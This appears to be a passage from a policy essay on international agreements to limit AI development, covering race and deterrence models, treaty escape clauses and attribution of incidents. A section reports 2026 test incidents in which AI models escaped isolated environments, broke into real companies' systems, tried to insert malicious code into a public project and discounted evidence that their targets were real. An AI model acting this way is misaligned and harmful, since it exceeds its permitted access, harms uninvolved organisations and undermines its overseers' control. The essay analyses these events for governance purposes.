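The model assumes two governments that know each other's payoffs and never misread each other's actions. It leaves out allies, companies and domestic politics, and it counts the people a violation harms only as part of one side's payoff, if at all. Because retaliation is permanent, a single false alarm would end the limit for good. Meeting the condition also makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it. If each government expects the other to cheat, both will cheat, however high δ is.

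### Retaliating by resuming development

If one party breaks a compute cap, the others can retaliate in kind by resuming training above the cap. Retaliating this way takes weeks or months, and by then the violator may have what it wanted.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, argue that the standard repeated game fails to capture that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive only once and end the game. They define AGI as AI that can replace human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. In their model, two countries choose in each round between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to safety. The first to reach AGI receives A and the other receives B. If AGI arrives while either is accelerating, both also lose *c*, which represents dangers such as losing control of the system.

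In a single round in which AGI is certain to arrive, two countries at the same pace each have a 50 percent chance of being first. A country that stays at baseline while its rival accelerates has a smaller chance, *x*. Accelerating alone therefore gains a country (0.5 − *x*)(A − B) before subtracting the cost, *c*, where A is the value of first place and B is the value of second. If A is 10, B is 2 and *x* is 0.25, the gain is 0.25 × 8 = 2. Both countries accelerate if *c* is below 2. If *c* is above 2, mutual restraint is stable, but so is a race, because a country that expects its rival to accelerate still does better by accelerating too.

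When the game repeats, the chance that AGI does *not* arrive in a given round plays much of the role of δ. If that chance is high, the threat of permanent retaliation can keep both countries at baseline, provided that the ordinary returns from AI in the meantime are higher when both go slowly than when both hurry. Many companies would dispute that going slowly brings higher returns. Abraham and colleagues keep the chance fixed, but if it fell as AGI came closer, the threat would weaken just when cheating became most dangerous. *To regulate or not* (2019), which presents an earlier model of the AI race, also stresses that anyone designing regulations needs to understand the race's time-scale.

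Retaliation can also hurt the side that carries it out. Abraham and colleagues assume in their model that one accelerating country creates the full harm *c*, so a second adds no danger, but they acknowledge that it might. In the example above, a country gains 2 by matching an accelerating rival. If its own acceleration added more than 2 in expected harm, retaliating would leave it worse off, and the rival might reasonably doubt that it would follow through.

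Aarne and Petrie are more optimistic. They set the value of continued cooperation at 1 and of winning a race at 1.5, and assume a 10 percent chance that a race ends in a catastrophe, worth 0 to everyone. Cheating first is then worthwhile only if it gives more than a 74 percent chance of winning, since 1 ÷ (1.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.74. But if winning is worth 2, the threshold drops to 56 percent. They also treat losing to a rival as no better than a catastrophe, though they concede that a state would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI. Giving defeat a higher value than catastrophe would make cheating more tempting.

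Their analysis also shows a trade-off between preventing cheating and being able to respond to it. If an agreement only monitors chips, the other parties can start using their own for forbidden work as soon as they detect a breach. This makes retaliation quick, but the agreement's collapse could set off a sudden and dangerous race. If controls built into the chips enforce the rules, cheating is much harder, but a state that gets around the controls may pull ahead while its rivals' chips are still blocked from forbidden work.

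### The Manhattan Trap

If racing alone is worse than mutual restraint (T is lower than R), the threshold for δ is negative. Neither side then needs to threaten retaliation, although each still has to believe that the other will hold back. Katzke and Futerman argue that the race to build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans, is such a case.

The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and put their own survival first. On those assumptions, a rival might attack an American project, and secrecy would not solve the problem, because the rival could steal the research and keep up if its spies got in, and would have more reason to use force if they didn't.

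Even if the project survives this, it could lose control of a system able to defeat any army, which would be disastrous. A lead that large implies very fast progress, which would leave little time to develop methods of control. Even if the system remained under control, the few people in charge of it could overpower the rest of their own country, and the United States might lose the democracy it had entered the race to defend.

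Katzke and Futerman call this situation a trust dilemma. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back, 1 if both race, 2 if it races alone, and 0 if it holds back alone. If *r* is the chance that the other state is holding back, restraint is at least as good as racing when 10r ≥ 2r + (1 − r), or r ≥ 1/9. A state would need only about 11 percent confidence that its rival is holding back, which is why they say verification could be far from perfect.

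That figure depends heavily on the payoffs. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, the situation would still be a trust dilemma, but each state would need 50 percent confidence. In another example from the same paper, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if America does not. A government concerned only with survival would build, because it is 80 percent confident in China's restraint and would need to be more than 90 percent confident to hold back. Katzke and Futerman would presumably reply that war and the concentration of power raise the risk of building well above 10 percent. The argument therefore depends on governments believing in those dangers too.

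*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) includes a disagreement about whether AGI would let a state safely disarm a nuclear rival. The political scientist James Fearon argues that it would not work against a well-prepared rival, because the attacker could never test such a strike under real conditions and the defender could use decoys or move its weapons around. If he is right, states have less to gain from racing to build AGI, but also less reason to attack a rival that races. Karl Mueller replies in effect that leaders act on what they believe, so a government that wrongly expected a rival to disarm it might still attack first.

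The behaviour of the United States and China raises another doubt. Tan points out in *The Suicide Region* that both have been speeding up investment in AI while acknowledging that it could cause a global catastrophe. One possible reason is that each step looks like ordinary economic progress, so no government ever has to decide whether to race for superintelligence.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) largely support Katzke and Futerman. They doubt that a lead would last, since a competitor could steal the model or sabotage the project. They also deny that a true race had begun by mid-2025, when researchers still moved between countries and anyone could download many advanced models. They decline to say what a state should do if its rival is *certain* to race. They consider such certainty unrealistic, because a state can influence its rival's choice, and racing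 could cause the race it fears.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states would sabotage a rival's bid for dominance before it succeeded. The injured side would not have to catch up with its rival to impose this penalty. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes possible steps ranging from cyberattacks and corrupting a model to destroying data centres or chip supply chains. It adds that stability would require each side to see what the other is doing and be able to disrupt it.

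In the model above, restraint fails when *q*, the chance that cheating wins a lasting lead, is above about 44 percent. If *q* were 60 percent, sabotage that stopped the cheat a little more than a quarter of the time would lower it below that limit. So the threat of sabotage would not need to be very reliable, as long as carrying it out did not start a war.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer several critics of MAIM. They stress that it differs from nuclear deterrence because the attack comes before the danger is complete, and they compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. Their main example of something to deter is fully autonomous AI research, in which AI systems design their successors with little human oversight.

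Some critics doubt that the threat would deter anyone. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, argue that a state that stops its project loses it, just as it would if a rival sabotaged it, so it may as well try. Mazarr has since written, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, that the threat is not credible, because neither country could carry out the necessary strikes without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that large data centres are hard to hide underground, that security at most AI companies is lax, and that the chip supply chain is fragile. A state that pressed on would have to spend heavily on protection and would reveal its intentions. Their reply is a fair argument that sabotage could delay a project, but it partly concedes that the threat of sabotage may not deter a state from trying.

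AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would find it harder to follow a rival's progress than MAIM assumes. David Abecassis warned that autonomous research might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections allow months or years, and that poor visibility makes any race dangerous, with or without MAIM. They are right about visibility, but the lack of it does more damage to a strategy that depends on knowing when to strike.

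The boundary of fully autonomous AI research is also much less clear than "no gas". AI systems can gradually take over the research as people supervise less of it, and states may disagree about when it has become fully autonomous. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that vague threats can work. No rival has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack, although the United States has never specified what would provoke a nuclear response. But an attack on a power grid is probably easier to recognise than the point at which research becomes fully autonomous.

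Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry most about escalation. As companies improve their defences against hackers and spies, missiles may become the only form of sabotage that still works. A state might fire them at a data centre because it wrongly believed the most advanced training run was inside. They also expect the threat of sabotage to weaken, because better algorithms and chips will allow developers to do without the largest data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM is a temporary measure, to be used for some years until states can move to a more verifiable system.

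*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the rivalry between the United States and China as a game. In a single round, both countries choose sabotage, although cooperation would bring more growth. Repeating the game makes the rivalry worse, as does adding the option of a pre-emptive strike. Cooperation becomes possible when the model includes shared risks that accumulate over time.

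MAIM would also be hard to maintain in a crisis. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to protect their AI projects so heavily that rivals see it as an escalation, but armed forces that expected a war would want heavy protection. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) instead favors making the United States resilient enough to cope with a rival's advances, which does not depend on either side leaving itself open to attack.

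### Which obligations should depend on the other side

There is a good case for making a compute cap conditional on the other parties' compliance. If a government would keep the cap whatever its rival did, the rival could cheat without losing anything. A conditional cap is also easier to sign, because no party has to fear being the only one bound by it.

But making a limit conditional on the other side's compliance gives a government that wants to escape it a reason to look for violations, as Germany may have done in the autumn of 1939. Retaliation can also harm people who had no part in the violation, such as the neutral sailors killed in the Bristol Channel.

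Whether a party should be able to suspend an obligation in retaliation depends partly on whom the obligation protects. A cap on training protects each party from falling behind the other, and a party that cheats has a weak claim to that protection. A duty to rescue survivors or spare neutral ships protects people who have not cheated, so they should not lose that protection when a government cheats. The Yugoslavia tribunal took a similar view when it rejected reciprocity as a defence to serious crimes.

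One AI agreement could contain both kinds of obligation. If a rival trained a model above the cap, a government could reasonably do the same. But the rival's breach would not be a good reason to let a machine decide on nuclear launch, or to stop guarding models that could help terrorists build biological weapons. Either step would endanger the government's own citizens and countries that had not broken the agreement. Fearon thinks the spread of such weapons to individuals and small groups is a greater danger from AGI than war between great powers.

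A government is less likely to keep an unconditional duty when doing so requires a large sacrifice. If its rival cheats, the government must accept S, the payoff for restraint alone, when it could have P, the payoff when neither side shows restraint. A submarine can often help survivors without giving up much military advantage, but Germany would have had to give up much of its campaign to let every neutral ship through. Similarly, a government might keep running AI safety tests that take a few days while a rival cheats, but probably not tests that take six months.

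Unconditional duties also weaken deterrence, because a state that breaks a limit has less to fear if its enemy must still protect that state's civilians. The enemy could retaliate in some other way, such as by lifting a cap on AI training, though Morrow's records show little retaliation of that kind.

The hardest case is a cap meant to prevent a catastrophe, because it protects everyone, including countries that never signed. If one party breaks it, the others increase the danger by breaking it too, but they may fall permanently behind if they do not. The proportional increases in the naval treaty of 1930 suggest a compromise. An AI agreement could raise the cap by a fixed amount after a breach, which would let the other parties respond without removing the limit.

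## Exceptions, suspension and withdrawal

Governments may want to loosen a limit even when no party has cheated. War may look likely, or a country outside the agreement may be building what the parties have given up. If the agreement offers no lawful way to respond, they may simply break it. If it makes leaving too easy, it will not hold them under pressure. There are four main ways out:

- An exception permits certain conduct for as long as the agreement lasts. Article 22, for example, let a warship sink a merchant ship that persistently refused to stop.
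- A release frees a party if its opponent breaks the limit, as many governments' reservations to the ban on gas did.
- A suspension lifts the limit for a time, after which it is supposed to apply again.
- A withdrawal ends a party's obligations for good, usually after a period of notice.

### When treaty law lets a state out

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets default rules for leaving or suspending a treaty. Robert Kolb, a law professor in Geneva, goes through them in *Ukraine's Suspension of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (Lieber Institute, 2026).

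One ground for suspending a treaty is material breach, which means repudiating the treaty or violating a provision essential to its purpose. Any party to a treaty with many members may suspend its own obligations if one member's breach radically changes the position of all the others. A secret training run above a compute cap would probably qualify. But a breach does not release anyone from the provisions of humanitarian treaties that protect people, so a government could not cite a breach to justify abandoning shipwrecked sailors.

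A fundamental change of circumstances is much harder to establish. The old circumstances must have been an essential basis for the parties' consent, and the change must be one they did not foresee and must radically transform what they still have to do. According to Kolb, no international tribunal has accepted this argument since the convention entered into force. Finke suggests that the argument might apply to an AI agreement if a country outside it gained a realistic chance of overtaking the members. However, negotiators would almost certainly discuss that possibility, and a change they had foreseen would not count, so they would do better to provide for it in the agreement.

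Arms control treaties often let a party withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. The party has to give notice and usually an explanation, but no one else has to agree. The United States used such a clause in 2002 to leave the 1972 treaty on missile defences. President George W. Bush complained that the treaty hindered the development of defences against terrorists and "rogue" states. Since the treaty's purpose was to limit missile defences, he came close to citing the limit itself as the reason to leave.

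North Korea gave notice in 1993 that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, then changed its mind before the notice period ended. It announced its withdrawal again in 2003, citing American hostility, and many governments still do not recognise that withdrawal. The notice period gave diplomats time to negotiate in 1993, but it could not stop a government that was determined to leave.

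If a treaty has no withdrawal clause, a party generally cannot leave unless all the others consent, the parties meant to allow withdrawal, or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw.

### A limit that could rise by degrees

The naval treaty that Britain, France and the United States signed in London on 25 March 1936 had an unusual number of provisions for loosening its limits. Its text, in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, capped battleships at 35,000 tons and their guns at 14 inches. If any party to the 1922 naval treaty failed to accept the gun limit by 1 April 1937, the limit would rise to 16 inches. Britain drew up a formal request asking Japan, which had left the talks, to accept the 14-inch limit. According to a 1937 telegram published by the US State Department's Office of the Historian, Britain also wanted Japan to avoid any step that would make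 other powers invoke the treaty's escalator clause and "bring the whole Treaty system to the ground". Japan refused, and the gun limit rose to 16 inches.

The escalator clause, Article 25, let the parties exceed the treaty's limits if an outside country built ships that did. By early 1938 there were reports that Japan was building battleships above 35,000 tons, and Japan would not discuss its plans. The Office of the Historian's *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)* (1938), a telegram of 8 March, shows that Washington wanted freedom to choose the size and guns of its own ships, with no new upper limit, and admitted that the evidence was not completely convincing. France had been unable to confirm the reports either. In a later draft, the Americans proposed to cite Japan's refusal to give information, which they said left the parties no choice but to accept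 the reports.

The suspicion was correct this time, although treating silence as evidence is risky, as Iraq later showed. Japan had laid down the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons, in November 1937. Japanese naval circles nevertheless said that American escalation would force Japan to build bigger ships, according to *Navy Strength*, an April 1938 press report on Papers Past. In the same report, France promised to stay within 35,000 tons unless another European power exceeded that limit.

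On 30 June 1938 the three governments signed a protocol that raised the ceiling to 45,000 tons (Office of the Historian, *Protocol signed June 30, 1938*). They had consulted each other and agreed on a higher limit instead of none, which is about the best one can expect from an escalator clause. The protocol did nothing to restrain Japan. If the United States had secured the removal of the upper limit, as it wanted, the clause would have had the same effect as a withdrawal.

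The treaty also dealt with events that Article 25 did not cover. If a party wanted to depart from its declared building plans because circumstances had changed, it had to tell the others how and why, according to the official print in Papers Past. Another party's building within the limits did not count as a change of circumstances. In war, a party could suspend any obligation that materially affected its naval defence, but it had to specify which obligations it was suspending.

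### Leaving the bans on mines and cluster munitions

In 2022, Scharre and Lamberth counted the bans on landmines and cluster munitions as successes. Since then, states near Russia have begun to withdraw from the treaties.

Lithuania was the first state to leave the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions, which scatter many small explosives over a wide area. It gave notice on 6 September 2024, and its withdrawal took effect on 6 March 2025 (United Nations, *Convention on Cluster Munitions*, 2025). Lithuania argued that it needed every means of deterrence and that Russia used these weapons (NV, *Vilnius exits cluster munitions treaty, citing Russian threat*, 2025). It promised to collect unexploded munitions as soon as possible after any operation. The treaty's *Statement of the 13MSP Presidency on Lithuania's effective withdrawal* (2025) called the decision unprecedented and warned that it could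 erode the norm. The International Committee of the Red Cross objected that leaving any humanitarian treaty weakens the protection of people in war (*Reneging on cluster munitions ban endangers civilian lives and erodes IHL*).

Twelve days after Lithuania's exit, the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the landmine treaty as well. This treaty, the Ottawa Convention of 1997, bans the production, storage, transfer and use of mines that a person sets off by contact or approach. Liang (2025), in *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty*, reports that the ministers cited growing threats to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus. They wanted to give their forces "flexibility and freedom of choice", according to JURIST's *Poland, Baltic states recommend withdrawing from Ottawa Convention over security concerns* (2025). Finland's prime minister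 announced a similar position in April. All five states then gave the required six months' notice:

| State | Notice | Withdrawal took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

Lithuania's foreign minister, Kęstutis Budrys, called Putin's Russia the greatest long-term threat to Europe's existence, according to The Brussels Times' *Estonia and Lithuania withdraw from landmine treaty*. Ukrinform's *Finland officially withdraws from Ottawa landmine treaty* reports that Finland cited its worsening security. Poland had dismantled its entire stockpile of these mines by 2016, according to Sandboxx, so it had to rebuild from nothing.

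At least 22 member states, the UN secretary-general, the Red Cross and more than 100 Nobel laureates expressed deep concern about the withdrawals from the Mine Ban Treaty, according to Human Rights Watch (2025). The mine-clearance charity MAG objected to the harm that mines do to civilians but acknowledged that the departing states had legitimate fears. Treaty members expressed "regret" at their meeting in Geneva in December 2025, according to *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026). New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, thought this too weak.

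It is too early to say how the withdrawals have affected civilians. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that mines killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020, and attributes this partly to new use and production. The five withdrawals can hardly have contributed, because the earliest took effect four days before the year ended. But Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to produce mines.

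None of the five accused another member of cheating. The threat came from Russia, which had never joined, and the treaty did not release members from the ban when they faced an enemy outside it. A reservation like those on gas would have let members use mines against Russia and stay in the treaty. It would also have allowed mines against any other non-member, including the United States and China, so the ban would have protected far fewer people. A promise not to use mines first would not have helped much either, because a defender has to lay them before the enemy arrives.

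This is a difficulty for Wan and colleagues, who want willing states to write a treaty on autonomous weapons without waiting for the major powers. Their model is the cluster munitions treaty. A coalition launched those negotiations in 2007, set a two-year deadline and allowed voting, so no single state had a veto. The treaty gained 111 signatories, but not the United States, Russia or China. Wan and colleagues argue that it still damaged the reputation of states that used the weapons. That may be true, but the members that border a powerful outsider are the most likely to leave.

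### Ukraine and the wartime lock

Ukraine could not leave in the same way. Under Article 20 of the landmine treaty, a withdrawing state that is at war when its six-month notice period ends remains bound until the war is over. President Zelensky signed a decree on withdrawal on 29 June 2025, but the law that parliament passed on 15 July suspended the treaty instead. The vote was 299 to 0, with 334 members present. *Challenging Ukraine's Mine Ban Treaty Suspension* (2025), by Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, reproduces Ukraine's notice to the UN, which dated the suspension from 17 July and cited the Vienna Convention but no particular article.

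Two lawyers at Ukraine's defence ministry, Inna Zavorotko and Oleksii Plotnikov, explain Ukraine's reasoning in the Lieber Institute's *Tentative Remarks on Ukraine's Suspension of the Ottawa Convention* (2025). Ukraine relied on a fundamental change of circumstances, citing Russia's extensive use of mines, the failure of the Budapest Memorandum's security assurances, and what it said was Russia's intention to exterminate Ukrainians as a nation. It chose suspension because it meant to return to the treaty once the threat had passed.

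The lawyers add that Ukraine, while already under attack, had cut its stockpile from about 5.6 million mines in 2015 to 3.4 million in 2020. In 2016 and 2018 it asked the other members to address aggression by a non-member, and got no answer. Russia has since used at least thirteen types of these mines. Zavorotko and Plotnikov write that the claim that mines were ineffective did not convince Ukrainians who had watched Russian minefields stop Ukraine's offensive.

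Human Rights Watch (2025) replied that the treaty bans mines "under any circumstances", and that members cannot invoke changed circumstances during an armed conflict. *States Parties Affirm*, by Norwegian People's Aid, lists Norway, Belgium, Austria, Switzerland, New Zealand and Colombia among the states that formally objected. At the December meeting, which Ukraine did not attend, members concluded that the treaty "does not allow the suspension of its operation".

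Kolb is less certain. He agrees that Ukraine could not suspend the treaty at once, partly because the Vienna Convention requires a state to follow a procedure involving the other parties. A suspension under the treaty's own withdrawal clause would also have to wait for the end of the war, and Russia cannot have committed a material breach of a treaty it never joined. But he thinks one can argue that Ukraine accepted the ban on the implied condition that it would not have to face an enemy using mines. The objectors still seem to have the better case, because the negotiators foresaw that a member might want to leave during a war and wrote a clause for it.

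No court is likely to settle the question, and Zavorotko and Plotnikov doubt that anyone could hold Ukraine responsible. The rule against withdrawing during a war has kept Ukraine legally bound, but Ukraine still does not accept this.

The rule that a withdrawal cannot take effect during a war may also have encouraged the other departures. A government that expects to need mines in a war has to leave while it is still at peace, as all five did. Kolb worries that such clauses could discourage states from joining humanitarian treaties. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons has a similar rule, with twelve months' notice, and no nuclear-armed state has signed it.

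### Four months' notice

For an AI agreement, Finke recommends an initial term of five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the compute cap. If the parties could not agree on these, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A party could leave earlier because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

The four-month notice period is based on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement acquires enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building a data centre for them. Finke assumes the build would take four months, which is the record, although the fastest one now planned for a very large data centre would take twelve. A member that gave notice as soon as construction began would be free to train larger models by the time the outsider could start. Four months is fairly short by historical standards. It is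 at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements that Koremenos and Nau analysed in 2010, so roughly seven in ten had longer notice periods.

Finke's calculation is about protecting a member from an outsider, but the other members also need protection from a member that leaves. A leading AI power would already have its data centres. With the 100,000 chips of the breakout example, it could complete a training run at the cap 29 days after its four months' notice expired. The others would have about five months' warning, far more than they would get from a secret breach. This is a good reason to allow withdrawal, provided that a government in a hurry waits for the notice to expire. While it waited, it could buy chips and prepare data, and the fastest builders could add a data centre.

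If no one outside the agreement could build frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause, citing the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty. That treaty is an odd example, because any party could end the whole treaty after a minimum term of about fourteen years, with two years' notice and no explanation, and Japan did so. It is better evidence for a fixed term in which nobody may leave than for omitting a withdrawal clause.

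*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, is much stricter. A withdrawing state would give twelve months' notice and spend that time helping the others certify that it could not build dangerous AI after leaving. If it tried anyway, the others could take protective action against it. The draft also raises the possibility of keeping important AI infrastructure in third countries, where it could be seized or destroyed if its owner withdrew. Leaving the treaty would therefore not free a state from the limit. This suits the remaining members, but a government that feared being trapped might refuse to sign.

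A rule that delayed withdrawal from a compute cap until a war ended would have the same drawback as the one on mines, since governments that expected a war would give notice early. Suspension is even less suitable, because a government that trained a powerful model during a suspension would still have it afterwards and could hide copies, whereas an army can clear its minefields and destroy its stocks when a war ends. If an agreement allowed suspension, the 1936 requirement to name each suspended obligation would be worth copying. A party might then suspend the cap but still have to report its training runs and protect its models from theft.

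### A training run for cyber defence

National security exceptions tempt negotiators because they make an agreement easier to sign. Suppose the cap is 10²⁶ operations and a state with 100,000 chips announces a run of 5 × 10²⁶. It says the model will find and repair flaws in the software that runs its power grid.

The claim may be sincere, but the same model could find flaws to exploit in an attack, and it would probably be good at AI research too. Other governments would have to judge the state's intentions, much as submarine captains had to guess what a merchant ship would do.

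If the agreement lets each party do whatever *it considers* necessary for its security, a state can exceed the cap by calling a large training run cyber defence, without having to prove that the run is necessary. Its rivals can do the same, so the cap would bind only governments unwilling to make that claim.

The 1936 treaty contains a better model, which let each government judge whether it needed an exception but not how far the exception went. The parties had agreed not to build certain larger cruisers before 1943, but any of them could do so if it believed another country's cruiser building threatened its security. It had to notify the others, give reasons and wait four months before starting a ship, and it could not go above 10,000 tons. The other parties then gained the same right.

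An AI agreement could do something similar:

| | Broad exception | Narrow exception |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the run | No limit | At most 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations |
| Notice | None | 30 days, with reasons |
| Inspection | None | Inspectors check the chips and the total computing work |
| Duration | Indefinite | Permission covers one run and expires after 60 days |
| Use of the model | Any | Only for the declared purpose, in declared data centres |
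| Other parties | They must guess what is happening | They may make a run of the same size |

At the speed assumed in the breakout example, the state's proposed run would take about 145 days. The largest run under the narrow exception would take about 35 days, which fits within the permission. Including the notice period, the other parties would have 65 days before the model was complete.

The size limit provides most of the protection here, because inspectors can measure computing work more reliably than they can judge a purpose. They could check the training data for signs of another purpose, but a state would be reluctant to show them material that revealed the weak points of its power grid. The time limit is weaker than it looks, because the state would keep the model after its permission to train ended. The restriction on use would be even harder to check after training, because the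 state could copy the model to an undeclared data centre.

The ceiling must also be a fixed number. If each new exception allowed a run 20 percent larger than the last, four uses would double the effective cap (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07). With a fixed ceiling, the worst outcome is that every party trains a model at 1.2 × 10²⁶, a modest escalation like the one the naval powers agreed on in 1938.

The state's plan would take almost five months to produce a model, so skipping the 30-day wait, as the state might demand, would not stop hackers who are already attacking its power grid. In an emergency the state could run its existing models on more chips, which a cap on training does not restrict. It should have to explain why that would not be enough before it could use any exception.

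A government convinced it needed the full 5 × 10²⁶ operations would find the narrow exception useless and might give notice of withdrawal instead. Under Finke's terms, it would wait four months and then train for 145 days, so the others would have almost nine months to prepare.

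## Accidents, false attribution and the authority to lift a limit

A notice period helps only if governments are willing to wait, and after a sudden attack they may not be. Stark set aside the submarine rule within hours of Pearl Harbor, and Britain bombed Berlin after a few lost German crews had bombed London. In the first hours and days, leaders usually know that something terrible has happened but not exactly what. It could be any of these:

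- An accident, where nobody intended the harm.
- An unauthorised act, where someone intended it but their government had not approved it.
- A deliberate attack, which a government ordered.

The victim can also blame the wrong country for any of them, which is false attribution.

An accident or an unauthorised act may call for an apology, compensation or a trial, but it is a poor reason to give up a limit. Lamberth and Scharre point out that governments have imperfect control over their armed forces, and that a limit is harder to keep if someone can break it by accident. Governments also have imperfect control over AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision.

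### AI models under test in the summer of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into computer systems. It had reduced the models' usual safeguards and meant to keep the tests isolated from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models escaped the test environment and, between 10 and 13 July, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models and data.

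Hugging Face noticed the intrusion within days but did not know who was responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, attributed the attack to an autonomous AI system. The company wrongly guessed that the attacker was using either a commercial model with its safeguards disabled or an unrestricted model that anyone could download. It also reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

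OpenAI also did not know at first that one of its models had caused the Hugging Face breach. It received a security alert about its own systems on 19 July, connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day and announced the connection on 21 July. It called the episode "an unprecedented cyber incident", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). One of its teams had seen models reach the internet without permission in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July had not understood what was happening.

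The news prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, which within a day turned up three cases of Claude models breaking into real organisations' systems, the earliest from April. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had left them connected. Two of the organisations had noticed nothing, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third. In August it found another case, from January, that the first search had missed.

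The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave the models it was testing internet access. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, models went beyond their task in 10 of 122 runs and took 19 actions directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that nine of those runs involved Claude Mythos 5. In the most serious run, the model tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human reviewer rejected it. AISI found no resulting harm.

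| Tester | When the models acted | Who noticed first | When the tester identified its models as the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 10–13 July, at Hugging Face | Hugging Face | 20 July |
| Anthropic | Earliest known case in January | Anthropic | 24 July for three cases, August for the other |
| AISI | 25–28 July | AISI | 28 July |

### Why these events are hard to classify

If asked on 16 July whether it had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI could honestly have said no. If the victim had been a Chinese company and Beijing had asked, the American government would probably have passed on the same answer. Four days later it would have had to retract the denial, and the retraction might have looked like a confession.

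Tracing an attack to the right computers can also mislead. AISI is part of the British government, so a foreign victim who followed the activity to its source would have found a state agency that studies cyberattacks. The victim could naturally have concluded that Britain had ordered an attack.

Investigators often infer an attacker's motive from what it takes, but that would not have worked well at Hugging Face. The models were looking for answers to a test, though from outside the intrusion looked like a patient, organised campaign. Most already had the answer they needed but wrongly believed that the scoring required more, so the intrusion gained them nothing.

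Even a developer with complete records can struggle to tell an accident from something worse. In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment (how reliably they act as people intend). By September it thought the models had discounted evidence that their targets were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, and it regretted relying on what Claude said it believed. One model had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target.

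AISI (2026) also concluded that failures of alignment had contributed to its incident. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security*, re-created the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for thinking the people it targeted were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, if asked directly, that real people would be harmed. A model's written reasoning is some of the best evidence of what it was doing, but it is not conclusive, and a foreign government would not normally have it.

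These incidents also give governments a new excuse. In 1940, Germany sank neutral ships and blamed mines. A government that ordered a cyberattack today could blame a model under test, and since July 2026 that would be believable.

The testers had switched off safeguards that the public versions of these models have, and AISI warns that it cannot say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. But armed forces that use models for cyber operations would probably switch off many of the same safeguards.

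AI can also speed up the investigation. Hugging Face used it to work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Safeguards on the commercial models it tried first blocked its requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so Hugging Face ran a downloadable model on its own computers. A government would benefit from having such a model ready before a crisis.

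### Hotlines, rules at sea and joint inquiries

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. The next year the two governments set up a direct teletype link, the original hotline. It may have been most useful on 8 June 1967, during the Six-Day War, when Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, apparently by mistake. President Johnson used the link to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that American aircraft heading for the area were only going to investigate. Without the message, Soviet commanders might have thought the United States was joining the war.

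A 1971 agreement required the United States and the Soviet Union to tell each other immediately about any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation. Under the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, their navies agreed to keep their ships at a safe distance, stop aiming guns and missiles at each other in mock attacks, and meet every year to review complaints. The agreement largely left out submerged submarines, which both sides wanted to keep hidden.

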